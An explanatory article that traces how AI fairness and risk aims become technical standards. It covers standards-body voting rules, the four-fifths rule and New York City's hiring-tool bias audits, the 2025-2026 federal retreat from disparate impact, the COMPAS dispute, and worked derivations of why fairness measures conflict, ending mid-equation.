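# How government directives turn AI risk and fairness goals into technical standards

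## From a policy goal to a test: the steps, the bodies and the terms

Technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) set shared terms, working practices, test methods or required results for AI systems and for the organisations that build and use them. Most come from organisations that exist to write standards, called standards bodies, and from a few government agencies that do similar work. Governments rely heavily on these bodies. Here, a directive means any binding instruction from a government (a law, an executive order or a formal request), not only the EU legal act of that name. A directive usually states an aim, such as managing risk or preventing discrimination, but rarely specifies what a developer should measure. American agencies faced this problem in 1978, when they issued guidelines on discrimination in hiring. European standards bodies face it now under the AI Act, the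 EU's 2024 law on AI systems.

Such an aim leaves much to be decided before anyone can test for it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists "fair with harmful bias managed" among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. Suppose two laboratories receive that phrase and a program that screens job applicants. One compares how often the program picks men and women, and the other counts how many good candidates of each sex it turns away. Both have tested for bias, but they may well reach opposite verdicts. A third laboratory might check whether a blind applicant can use the program at all. NIST warns that a system with fairly balanced predictions across groups can still shut out people with disabilities. To turn the phrase into a test, someone has to write instructions that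 independent laboratories can carry out "with similar outcomes", as *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) puts it.

### The chain from goal to evidence

Getting from the aim to a verdict on a particular system takes seven decisions. The table shows each one for the screening program, using invented requirements.

| Step | For the screening program | Who usually decides |
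|---|---|---|
| Goal | The program must not discriminate | Legislature or government |
| Definition | To discriminate is to miss good applicants from one group more often than from another | Legislature, courts or regulators; a standards body if they leave it open |
| Requirement | The developer must compare the groups before release | Regulator or standards body |
| Measure | The difference between the groups' miss rates | Standards body, drawing on researchers |
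| Test procedure | Which applicants to test on, how many, and under what conditions | Standards body or test laboratory |
| Pass mark | A difference of at most 5 percentage points | Regulator or sector body; often the developer |
| Evidence | A test report with the data behind it | Developer or outside auditor |

The right-hand column simplifies what happens in practice. NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that American regulators and courts had no uniform way of measuring impermissible bias, so standards bodies had no ready legal definition to copy. NIST also notes that views of fairness differ among cultures and with how a system is used, so there is little reason to expect one definition to suit everyone.

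Unlike a kettle or a ladder, an AI model can give different outputs to the same input, so a test standard cannot sensibly require identical results. Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility as the stability of the measured property. A laboratory first fixes the software versions and the random seeds (the starting numbers for the program's random choices) and takes a baseline measurement. It then varies the conditions in a controlled way to imitate real use and reports how much the measurement changes.

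Responsibility for setting the pass mark is the least settled. In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) assign laws to governments, standards and assessment procedures to standards organisations, tools and metrics to researchers and industry, and certification to developers and auditors, but they include no separate layer for the pass mark. In *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST says organisations should follow any limits set by law or by their sector, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance of their own.

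Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard could not do much better. A miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be intolerable in medical diagnosis, so they want general standards to supply the methods and sector standards to supply the numbers. This is persuasive for errors in general but less obviously right for discrimination, because a person's right not to suffer it is equally strong in every sector. They would presumably reply that the signs of bias still depend on context, which is why they prefer tests built on realistic scenarios to a single score.

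### Kinds of standard, and how a voluntary one comes to bind

A process standard lists what an organisation must do and record, without setting the result its system must reach. Although NIST's AI risk management framework is voluntary, its list of recommended outcomes, *AI RMF Core* (2023), includes a fairness item of this form, under which the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. A developer who finds a large gap between groups and documents it has met that item.

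A measurement method specifies only how to obtain a figure. Agarwal and Nene give as one example ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 document on assessing how well a machine-learning system sorts cases into classes. A performance standard goes further and sets the figure that a system must meet. For instance, a standard for software that helps doctors decide which patients to treat first might set the minimum share of serious cases that the software must detect.

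*Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, the Office of Management and Budget's circular to US federal agencies, favours performance standards because they state the required result and let the supplier choose the method. This approach requires agreement on the result, which is lacking for fairness. The circular also says that mainly empirical test methods will ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards with less objective content, and it excludes institutional codes of ethics from its definition of a standard. A formula for a miss rate is clearly empirical, whereas a limit on how far the miss rates of two groups may differ is not.

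These documents are voluntary when a standards body publishes them, but an agency can make one legally binding on everyone subject to a regulation by citing it in that regulation. OMB requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in regulation and purchasing instead of writing their own, unless using them would be unlawful or impractical. Agencies keep the power to decide how much risk is acceptable.

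In the EU, a harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and that the EU then cites in its Official Journal. A developer who follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. In its regulation on standardisation, the European Union (2012) expected lawmakers to define those requirements precisely so that standards bodies would not misread them, which is hard to do with a term like "fair".

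Under trade law, members of the World Trade Organization must also base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Standards can also bind suppliers without government involvement. If a hospital or bank cites a standard in a purchase contract, a supplier who ignores it breaches the contract.

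### Who writes the standards, and how they vote

NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and guidance and coordinates the federal government's work on AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are worldwide federations of national standards bodies that publish AI standards jointly as ISO/IEC. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, writes standards through its Standards Association. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, bring together Europe's national standards bodies and write the standards that support the AI Act.

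NIST can issue guidance on its own authority, while the other bodies work by consensus and ballot. Under the rules in ISO/IEC (2026), a standard begins as a proposal. The national bodies active in the relevant committee normally have 12 weeks to vote on it. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must promise to provide experts. A working group then writes a draft, with its members acting as independent experts rather than national delegates.

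The committee circulates the draft for comment, usually for eight weeks, and revises it until the chair finds a consensus. Consensus is defined as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and sustained opposition is not a veto. All the national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's active members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee makes technical changes afterwards, there is another vote. A project lapses if it has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months, though it can be extended once by up to a year.

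In the IEEE, individuals or organisations vote, not countries. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* allows no single interest, such as producers or users, more than a third of the places in a balloting group. A draft needs 75% approval to pass, and even then the drafters must consider every negative vote that comes with comments.

CEN and CENELEC weight their votes by country. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations* (2026), a CEN standard needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries voting for it must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. A CENELEC standard needs a simple majority of members and 71% of the weighted vote. The result binds national bodies more than an ISO/IEC ballot does, because they must then adopt the standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

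Under these procedures, approval depends on the vote count, so a measurement method can win wide support before anyone has shown that two laboratories get the same figure from it. ISO/IEC committees may run trials across several laboratories, and ISO/IEC pauses the project's timeline while they do. In January 2026, NIST (2026) still listed test methods and metrics among the AI standards that were urgently needed.

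### Risk, and why harm to rights resists a score

Much of this drafting concerns risk, which NIST defines as a composite of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. For machinery, engineers can often multiply the two. A pump that breaks down once every 1,000 days on average, and costs 20,000 euros to repair each time, has an expected loss of 20 euros a day. The engineer gets the breakdown rate from maintenance records and the cost from repair bills.

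It is hard to estimate how often job applicants are unjustly rejected, because nobody records which rejections are unjust. The employer does not find out how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and the applicant seldom learns the reason for the rejection. Severity is also hard to measure, because unequal treatment, unlike lost wages, has no agreed monetary value.

Adding up the cases also hides who is affected. A program that wrongly turns away 30 good applicants makes 30 errors whether they come from every part of the population or all from one minority, but the difference matters a great deal under discrimination law. NIST notes that harms can fall differently on different sub-groups, and that the people harmed are not always users of the system. It also cautions that measures can be oversimplified or gamed, and that failure to measure a risk does not show the risk to be either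 high or low. Human recruiters make mistakes too, but it is hard to construct a baseline for comparing the program with them because people and programs do the task differently.

### A hiring example

We can count some of the harm, at least in theory. Suppose a hiring tool screens 200 applicants from each of two groups and we know, as no employer could, who would do the job well.

| | Group A | Group B |
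|---|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Would do the job well | 100 | 50 |
| Tool picks | 100 | 50 |
| Picked, and would do the job well | 80 | 40 |
| Picked, but would not | 20 | 10 |
| Turned away, but would do the job well | 20 | 10 |
| Turned away, and would not | 80 | 140 |

Five rates follow from these counts. The "property" that the tool tries to predict is doing the job well.

| Rate | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
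|---|---|---:|---:|
| Selection rate | Share of the group that the tool picks | 100/200 = 50% | 50/200 = 25% |
| Base rate | Share of the group that truly has the property | 100/200 = 50% | 50/200 = 25% |
| False positive rate | Share of people without the property whom the tool picks | 20/100 = 20% | 10/150 = 6.7% |
| False negative rate | Share of people with the property whom the tool misses | 20/100 = 20% | 10/50 = 20% |
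| Positive predictive value | Share of the people picked who truly have the property | 80/100 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |

The false positive rate and the positive predictive value both depend on the 20 unsuitable people whom the tool picked from group A, but the first divides by everyone unsuitable and the second by everyone picked. "Positive" here means a favourable decision, so a false positive gives someone a chance at a job they would do badly, and a false negative denies a good applicant that chance. NIST names false positive and false negative rates as measures of accuracy. They become fairness measures, which are formulas that compare how a system treats people or groups, once someone calculates them for each group and compares the results.

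Small samples make such comparisons unreliable. If the tool actually misses 20% of good applicants in group B, then about 95 times in 100, a laboratory testing it on a fresh sample of 50 good applicants from that group would find that it missed between 5 and 15 of them, a false negative rate of 10% to 30%. With samples of that size, meeting a pass mark of 5 percentage points, like the invented one above, would depend largely on luck.

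An employer with real records could not fill in most of the second table. It can eventually learn the positive predictive value by tracking how the people it hires turn out, but the base rate and both error rates also require knowing how the people it rejected would have turned out. Only the selection rate can be calculated from each applicant's group and the tool's decision alone. The American agencies based their 1978 test on it, using the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Here, that is 25% divided by 50%, or 0.5.

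## The four-fifths rule in hiring, from 1978 to New York's bias audits

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it contains no measure of discrimination. In its early years, employers could argue that a rule was lawful if it applied equally to everyone, whatever its results. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company had required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often than white ones, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that a lack of discriminatory intent was no defence. Lawyers call the unequal effect of a neutral-looking practice disparate impact.

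The judgment left open how large a difference must be before an employer has to justify it. Four federal agencies supplied a figure in August 1978 with *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The agencies were the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, the Civil Service Commission, and the Departments of Labor and Justice. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (EEOC, 2024), the agencies compare the selection rates of race, sex and ethnic groups. They generally regard an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact", the guidelines' term for disparate impact.

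The hiring tool described earlier has a ratio of 0.5, well below the 0.8 threshold. To reach 0.8 without picking fewer people from group A, it would have to pick 80 from group B instead of 50. Only 50 people in group B would do the job well, so at least 30 of the 80 would be poor choices. A low ratio may therefore reflect a real difference between the applicants, and the agencies treated it as a reason to ask the employer for an explanation.

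### A guide for enforcement

The agencies allowed exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can still amount to adverse impact if the gap is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. If an employer keeps no records and a group is under-represented in the job compared with the labour market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data. In its official questions and answers, *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, the EEOC calls the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb for directing the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies, not a legal definition.

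A good ratio doesn't protect an employer in court either. The agencies look first at the result of the whole hiring process, which they call the "bottom line", and ordinarily take no action over its separate stages if the overall ratio is acceptable. This policy only governs which cases the agencies pursue. Connecticut once gave state employees seeking promotion a written test that 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. It then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, so the bottom line favoured the Black candidates. In 1982, the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* that candidates who had failed the test could still sue over it.

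### What an employer can show in reply

An employer with a low ratio can respond in several ways. If its numbers are too small to be reliable, it can offer figures from a longer period or from other employers who use the same test in a similar way. It can also replace the procedure or validate it, which means producing evidence that it picks people who can do the job.

The agencies accept three types of validation study. A criterion-related study shows that test scores correlate with later job performance, as measured by supervisors' ratings, for example. A content study shows that the test is a representative sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a characteristic that matters for the job, such as spatial reasoning. A criterion-related study would be the natural choice for the hiring tool, though the employer would have performance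 ratings only for the people it had hired.

The evidence must also fit the way the employer uses the procedure. A study that supports a simple pass-or-fail cut may not support ranking applicants, which is how many employers use screening software. If two procedures serve the employer about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact, so a validity study has to include a search for alternatives.

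Congress wrote a similar sequence into Title VII in 1991, partly to reverse a 1989 decision, *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, that had made it easier for employers to defend their practices. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity", or put the four-fifths rule into the statute.

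### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio does not show how many people it is based on. The last column of the table below gives the gap between two selection rates divided by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce if both groups were equally likely to be selected. Statisticians conventionally treat a gap of more than about two standard errors as significant.

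| People picked | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Against the 0.8 line | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 3 of 10 and 5 of 10 | 30% and 50% | 0.60 | Below | 0.9 |
| 50 of 200 and 100 of 200 (the hiring tool) | 25% and 50% | 0.50 | Below | 5.2 |
| 4,500 of 10,000 and 5,000 of 10,000 | 45% and 50% | 0.90 | Above | 7.1 |
| 900 of 1,000 and 980 of 1,000 | 90% and 98% | 0.92 | Above | 7.5 |

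In the smallest case, the employer picked only two more people from one group than from the other. If it had chosen eight of the 20 applicants at random, it would have picked unequal numbers from the two groups, and so fallen below 0.8, about 65% of the time. With 10,000 applicants in each group, a gap of 5 percentage points is far too large to be luck. The employer picked 500 fewer people from one group than from the other, yet the ratio is well above 0.8.

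The agencies' exceptions can cover both cases, but applying them takes judgement because the passage on adverse impact gives no figure for statistical or practical significance. Two investigators could agree on every count in the third row and still disagree about whether the employer has anything to explain.

The last row shows another weakness, which is that the rule is lenient towards procedures that most people pass, even when those who fail come largely from one group. Suppose a background check clears 98% of one group and 90% of another. The ratio is 0.92, but the second group's rejection rate is five times the first's, at 10% compared with 2%. It could rise to 21%, more than ten times the first group's rate, before the ratio fell below 0.8. The rule also uses only selection rates, so it cannot detect differences in how often a tool makes mistakes about each group.

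### New York City's bias audits

New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, centres on the same ratio. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

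The law defines a tool broadly. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) quotes the definition, which begins with "any computational process" derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics. The process must produce an output such as a score or recommendation, and must substantially assist or replace human discretion. In 2023, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection issued rules that greatly narrowed that last condition. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgement. An employer whose recruiters treat a score as one consideration among several can therefore conclude that it needs no audit.

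For tools the law covers, the rules require the auditor to calculate selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, for each race or ethnic category, and for each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The combinations are important because comparing only by sex and only by race can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 20 of 100 Black women, 40 of 100 Black men, 40 of 100 white women and 20 of 100 white men. The selection rate is 30% for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants, so the impact ratios for sex and race are both 1.0. Yet the tool selects Black women and white men at half the rate of Black men and white women.

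Dividing applicants into more groups also makes a low impact ratio more likely to occur by chance. Two sexes and seven race or ethnic categories make 14 combinations. If each group had 100 applicants and a tool selected from all of them at the same underlying rate of 50%, the highest rate in the audit would typically be about 58% and the lowest about 42%. The lowest impact ratio would then be a little over 0.7. The rules let auditors omit the ratio for categories that make up less than 2% of the data, which helps with very small groups but not in this example, where each group makes up about 7%.

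Many tools score applicants and leave the cutoff to the employer. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can miss disparities among the top scorers. If 100 people from each of two groups applied and 50 from each scored above the median, the audit would report a ratio of 1.0. But if the employer interviewed only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them came from one group, the ratio of the groups' interview rates would be 0.11.

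The rules set no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has met the audit requirement and may keep using the tool, although the published figure might help a rejected applicant sue under discrimination law. Local Law 144 prescribes how to measure bias and requires disclosure, but leaves the public and the courts to judge the results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the law as its case study, points to further gaps. An auditor may exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if the report discloses the choice. The city also largely let auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool.

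Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) raise similar concerns from practice in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They work for Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms, and collected audits conducted under the law while building software to automate them. They found problems with the data requirements, the range of groups covered and the impact ratio itself, among other things.

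### Who complied

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the first large check on employers. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, less than 5% in each case.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because some may have used no automated tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the narrow definition. An outsider cannot distinguish either group from employers that are ignoring the law, which is the situation the study's title refers to. Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. That is weak evidence that hiring tools in general treat groups evenly, because an employer with a poor result has good reason to stop using the tool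 or to decide that the law does not cover it.

New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. His auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate, whereas the city department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the department's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The department missed violations partly because it had particular trouble spotting them when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants in such cases often do not know that software has screened them, so they have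 no reason to complain.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and the department promised to adopt most of them. More inspections would help with employers who ignore the law, but would do less about those who use a tool and weigh its output just lightly enough to stay outside the definition. Only a change to the rules would cover those employers.

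### The federal retreat, 2025 and 2026

Meanwhile the federal government had turned against disparate-impact liability, the legal theory behind the ratio. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate such liability as far as possible. In the order's words, later quoted by the Justice Department, it creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. The Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped the theory from their civil rights work, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 the Justice Department (2025) also removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for recipients of federal funds.

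On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, declared the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The Office argues that the government may neither discriminate by race nor press private employers to do so. It also argues that nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group, and that validation is too burdensome for most employers. The guidelines list 34 essential documentation items for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. On this reasoning, employers who want to avoid both the paperwork and a lawsuit have an incentive to adjust their hiring until the ratios pass, which means making decisions by race.

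The Office's main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII. The case shows that fear of disparate-impact claims can push an employer into discriminating, but also that doing so is already illegal. The Office replies that employers face this pressure even when a disparate-impact claim would have failed. That is plausible, and the 14-group calculation above gives it some support, since an employer who compares enough groups will usually find one below 0.8. But the guidelines make allowance for gaps that are not statistically significant, and the Office relies on court cases and legal scholarship and gives no figures on how often employers adjust their hiring in this way.

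In place of the guidelines, the Office would treat a disparity only as a clue to intentional discrimination. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements would count as job-related unless they had no plausible connection with the work. The employer would only need to show that a practice was rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. A worker would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative existed. An employer could then probably defend the hiring tool with the 0.5 ratio without a validation study, by giving a sensible business reason for using it.

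Opponents dispute both the law and the likely results. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) objects that the Office ignored more than fifty years of settled law and what Congress intended in 1991. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. This is a serious problem for a test that looks for signs of intent, because an employer who buys a screening program may have no view about the patterns it has learned from past hiring, and a rejected applicant will struggle to show that anyone meant those patterns to exclude a particular group.

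The opinion does not change Title VII or bind the courts, as Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. But federal agencies have begun to remove the guidelines from their own rules. The Office of Personnel Management, which succeeded the Civil Service Commission, removed them from the rules for federal hiring effective 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. In August, the Labor Department rescinded a set of rules for federal contractors that included its copy of the guidelines. That change took effect on 26 October 2026, according to HR Daily Advisor.

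The EEOC's copy, which matters most to private employers, has lasted longer. The agency announced in its summer agenda that it meant to rescind the guidelines, and by October 2026 it had sent a proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Because this was only a proposal, the four-fifths rule remained on the books, though with little prospect of federal enforcement. In June, SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* quoted the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick, who noted that courts still cited the guidelines as the standard approach to evaluating selection practices.

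Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* suggests that some employers will be tempted to scale back their four-fifths calculations and validation studies now that the risk of a federal investigation has fallen. Investigators may also have less data, because in July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers give the make-up of their workforces by race and sex. Those reports leave out rejected applicants, so they cannot by themselves yield a selection rate, but they help investigators see where a group is under-represented. Employers in New York City must still obtain the ratios for any tool that Local Law 144 covers, because the city's law requires them independently of the federal guidelines.

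## Why measures of fairness conflict: the results of 2016 to 2018 and the replies

The impact ratio does not count mistakes, so measures that do can conflict with it and with each other. This became widely known in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of the county's scores through a public records request and checked who was arrested for a new crime within two years. It treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. The percentages below follow from the counts in its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

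| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: share of those labelled higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

A "positive" here is a prediction of crime, so a false positive harms the person, whereas in hiring it benefits them. ProPublica stressed the error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk label, and white reoffenders were far more likely than Black reoffenders to have a low-risk one. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS and now trades as Equivant, compared the predictive values, which are close, so a higher-risk label meant roughly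 the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that the journalists chose statistics that ignored the difference in base rates.

Both sides' calculations were correct, and moving the cutoff does not reconcile their results. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found similar predictive values at every cutoff from 4 upwards, but unequal error rates throughout.

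According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the journalists applied the wrong cutoff for screening dates, which inflated the overall reoffending rate in their data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The extra reoffenders raised the predictive values but barely affected the false positive rate, which depends only on people who did not reoffend. The journalists' main finding therefore still held after the correction.

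### Five definitions

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness measures. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, sorts those that compare groups into three families, which require equal selection rates, equal error rates, or scores that mean the same thing in every group. The table gives the best-known measures in each family and one measure that compares individuals. In the formulas, $G$ is a person's group, $Y$ is 1 if the person truly has the property, $\hat{Y}$ is 1 if the system picks them, and $S$ is a score between 0 and 1. The last column applies each definition to the hiring tool described earlier.

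| Measure | What must be equal | Formula | The hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rates | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b)$ | Fails: 50% and 25% |
| Equalised odds | False positive and false negative rates | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=b)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$ | Fails: false positive rates of 20% and 6.7% |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive values | $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=b)$ | Passes: 80% and 80% |
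| Calibration | The meaning of each score | $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=g) = s$ for every score and group | Does not apply: the tool gives no score |
| Individual fairness | Treatment of similar people | $D(M(x), M(z)) \le d(x, z)$ for any two people $x$ and $z$ | Unknown: nobody has defined "similar" |

The four-fifths rule is a loose version of demographic parity. Parity is appealing where every group has an equal claim to the jobs, but an employer can satisfy it while treating one group badly. In the textbook's example, a company hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully among applicants from one and carelessly among applicants from the other. The second group's recruits then do worse at work, which gives the company a reason to distrust that group.

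*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equalised odds to avoid a problem with demographic parity, which even a perfectly accurate system can fail. Equalised odds allows selection rates to differ between groups, but only as far as the groups differ in the property being predicted, so a perfectly accurate system always passes.

Predictive parity and calibration sound alike, but a calibrated system can lack predictive parity. For example, a system might pick everyone who scores above 0.5, with everyone it picks from group A scoring 0.9 and everyone it picks from group B scoring 0.6. If the scores are accurate, the system is calibrated, but its positive predictive values are 90% for group A and 60% for group B. Ordinary training also tends to produce calibrated scores, so a vendor who demonstrates calibration may have shown only that the training worked. In the textbook's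 example, a standard model was trained on US census data to predict income, without any adjustment for fairness, and its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) introduced individual fairness. For each person $x$, the system produces $M(x)$, a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. The distance between two people's probabilities, $D$, must be no greater than $d$, which measures how different the two people are for the task at hand. If $d$ is 0.1 for two applicants and one has a 70% chance of an interview, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%. The hard part is finding $d$. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they concede that justifying the assumption that $d$ is available is among the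 most challenging parts of their scheme. A standard that adopted the formula without specifying $d$ would leave nearly all the work undone.

### Why equal predictive values produce unequal errors

The COMPAS figures follow a pattern that Chouldechova expressed as an identity, which takes only a few steps to derive. In a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, $pN$ people have the property. The system finds a share $1-FNR$ of them, where $FNR$ is the false negative rate, so it makes $p(1-FNR)N$ correct picks. The positive predictive value, $PPV$, then fixes the number of wrong picks. At 80%, there is one wrong pick for every four correct ones, and in general there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ wrong picks for each correct one. Dividing the wrong picks by the $(1-p)N$ people without the property gives the false positive rate:

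$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

If two groups have the same $PPV$ and the same $FNR$, the last two terms are equal across the groups, so any difference in base rates must produce different false positive rates. In the hiring example, $PPV$ is 80% and $FNR$ is 20% in both groups. For group A, with a base rate of 50%, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B, with a base rate of 25%, it is 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 6.7%.

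The designer can equalise the false positive rates, but only by making something else worse. The first row below shows the original tool, and each of the other rows shows a version with one disparity removed.

| Version of the tool | Selection rate (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | False negative rate (A, B) | Positive predictive value (A, B) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 50%, 25% | 20%, 6.7% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 80% |
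| Picks 30 unsuitable people from B instead of 10 | 50%, 35% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 57% |
| Picks only 27 suitable and 7 unsuitable people from A | 17%, 25% | 7%, 6.7% | 73%, 20% | 79%, 80% |
| Picks 100 people from B, including all 50 suitable ones | 50%, 50% | 20%, 33% | 20%, 0% | 80%, 50% |

The second version satisfies equalised odds, but 43% of the people it selects from group B could not do the job. It also fails the four-fifths rule, with an impact ratio of 0.7. The third version equalises the predictive values by rejecting almost three-quarters of the good applicants in group A. The fourth achieves demographic parity, but half the people it selects from group B could not do the job.

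The same arithmetic accounts for much of the COMPAS dispute. If COMPAS's predictive value and false negative rate had been the same for white defendants as for Black defendants, its false positive rate would have been about 27% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants, so most of the gap that ProPublica found would have remained. Equivant was right that base rates matter. They explain why the burden fell more heavily on Black defendants who did not reoffend, but they do not show that this was acceptable.

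### The theorem and its two exceptions

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the property, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. They showed that no scoring method can meet all three unless perfect prediction is possible or the two groups have equal base rates.

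The reason is short enough to follow here. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let $u$ be the average score of people with the property and $v$ the average score of people without it, and assume that both are the same in the two groups. With base rates of 50% and 25%, we get two equations:

$$0.5u + 0.5v = 0.5 \qquad 0.25u + 0.75v = 0.25$$

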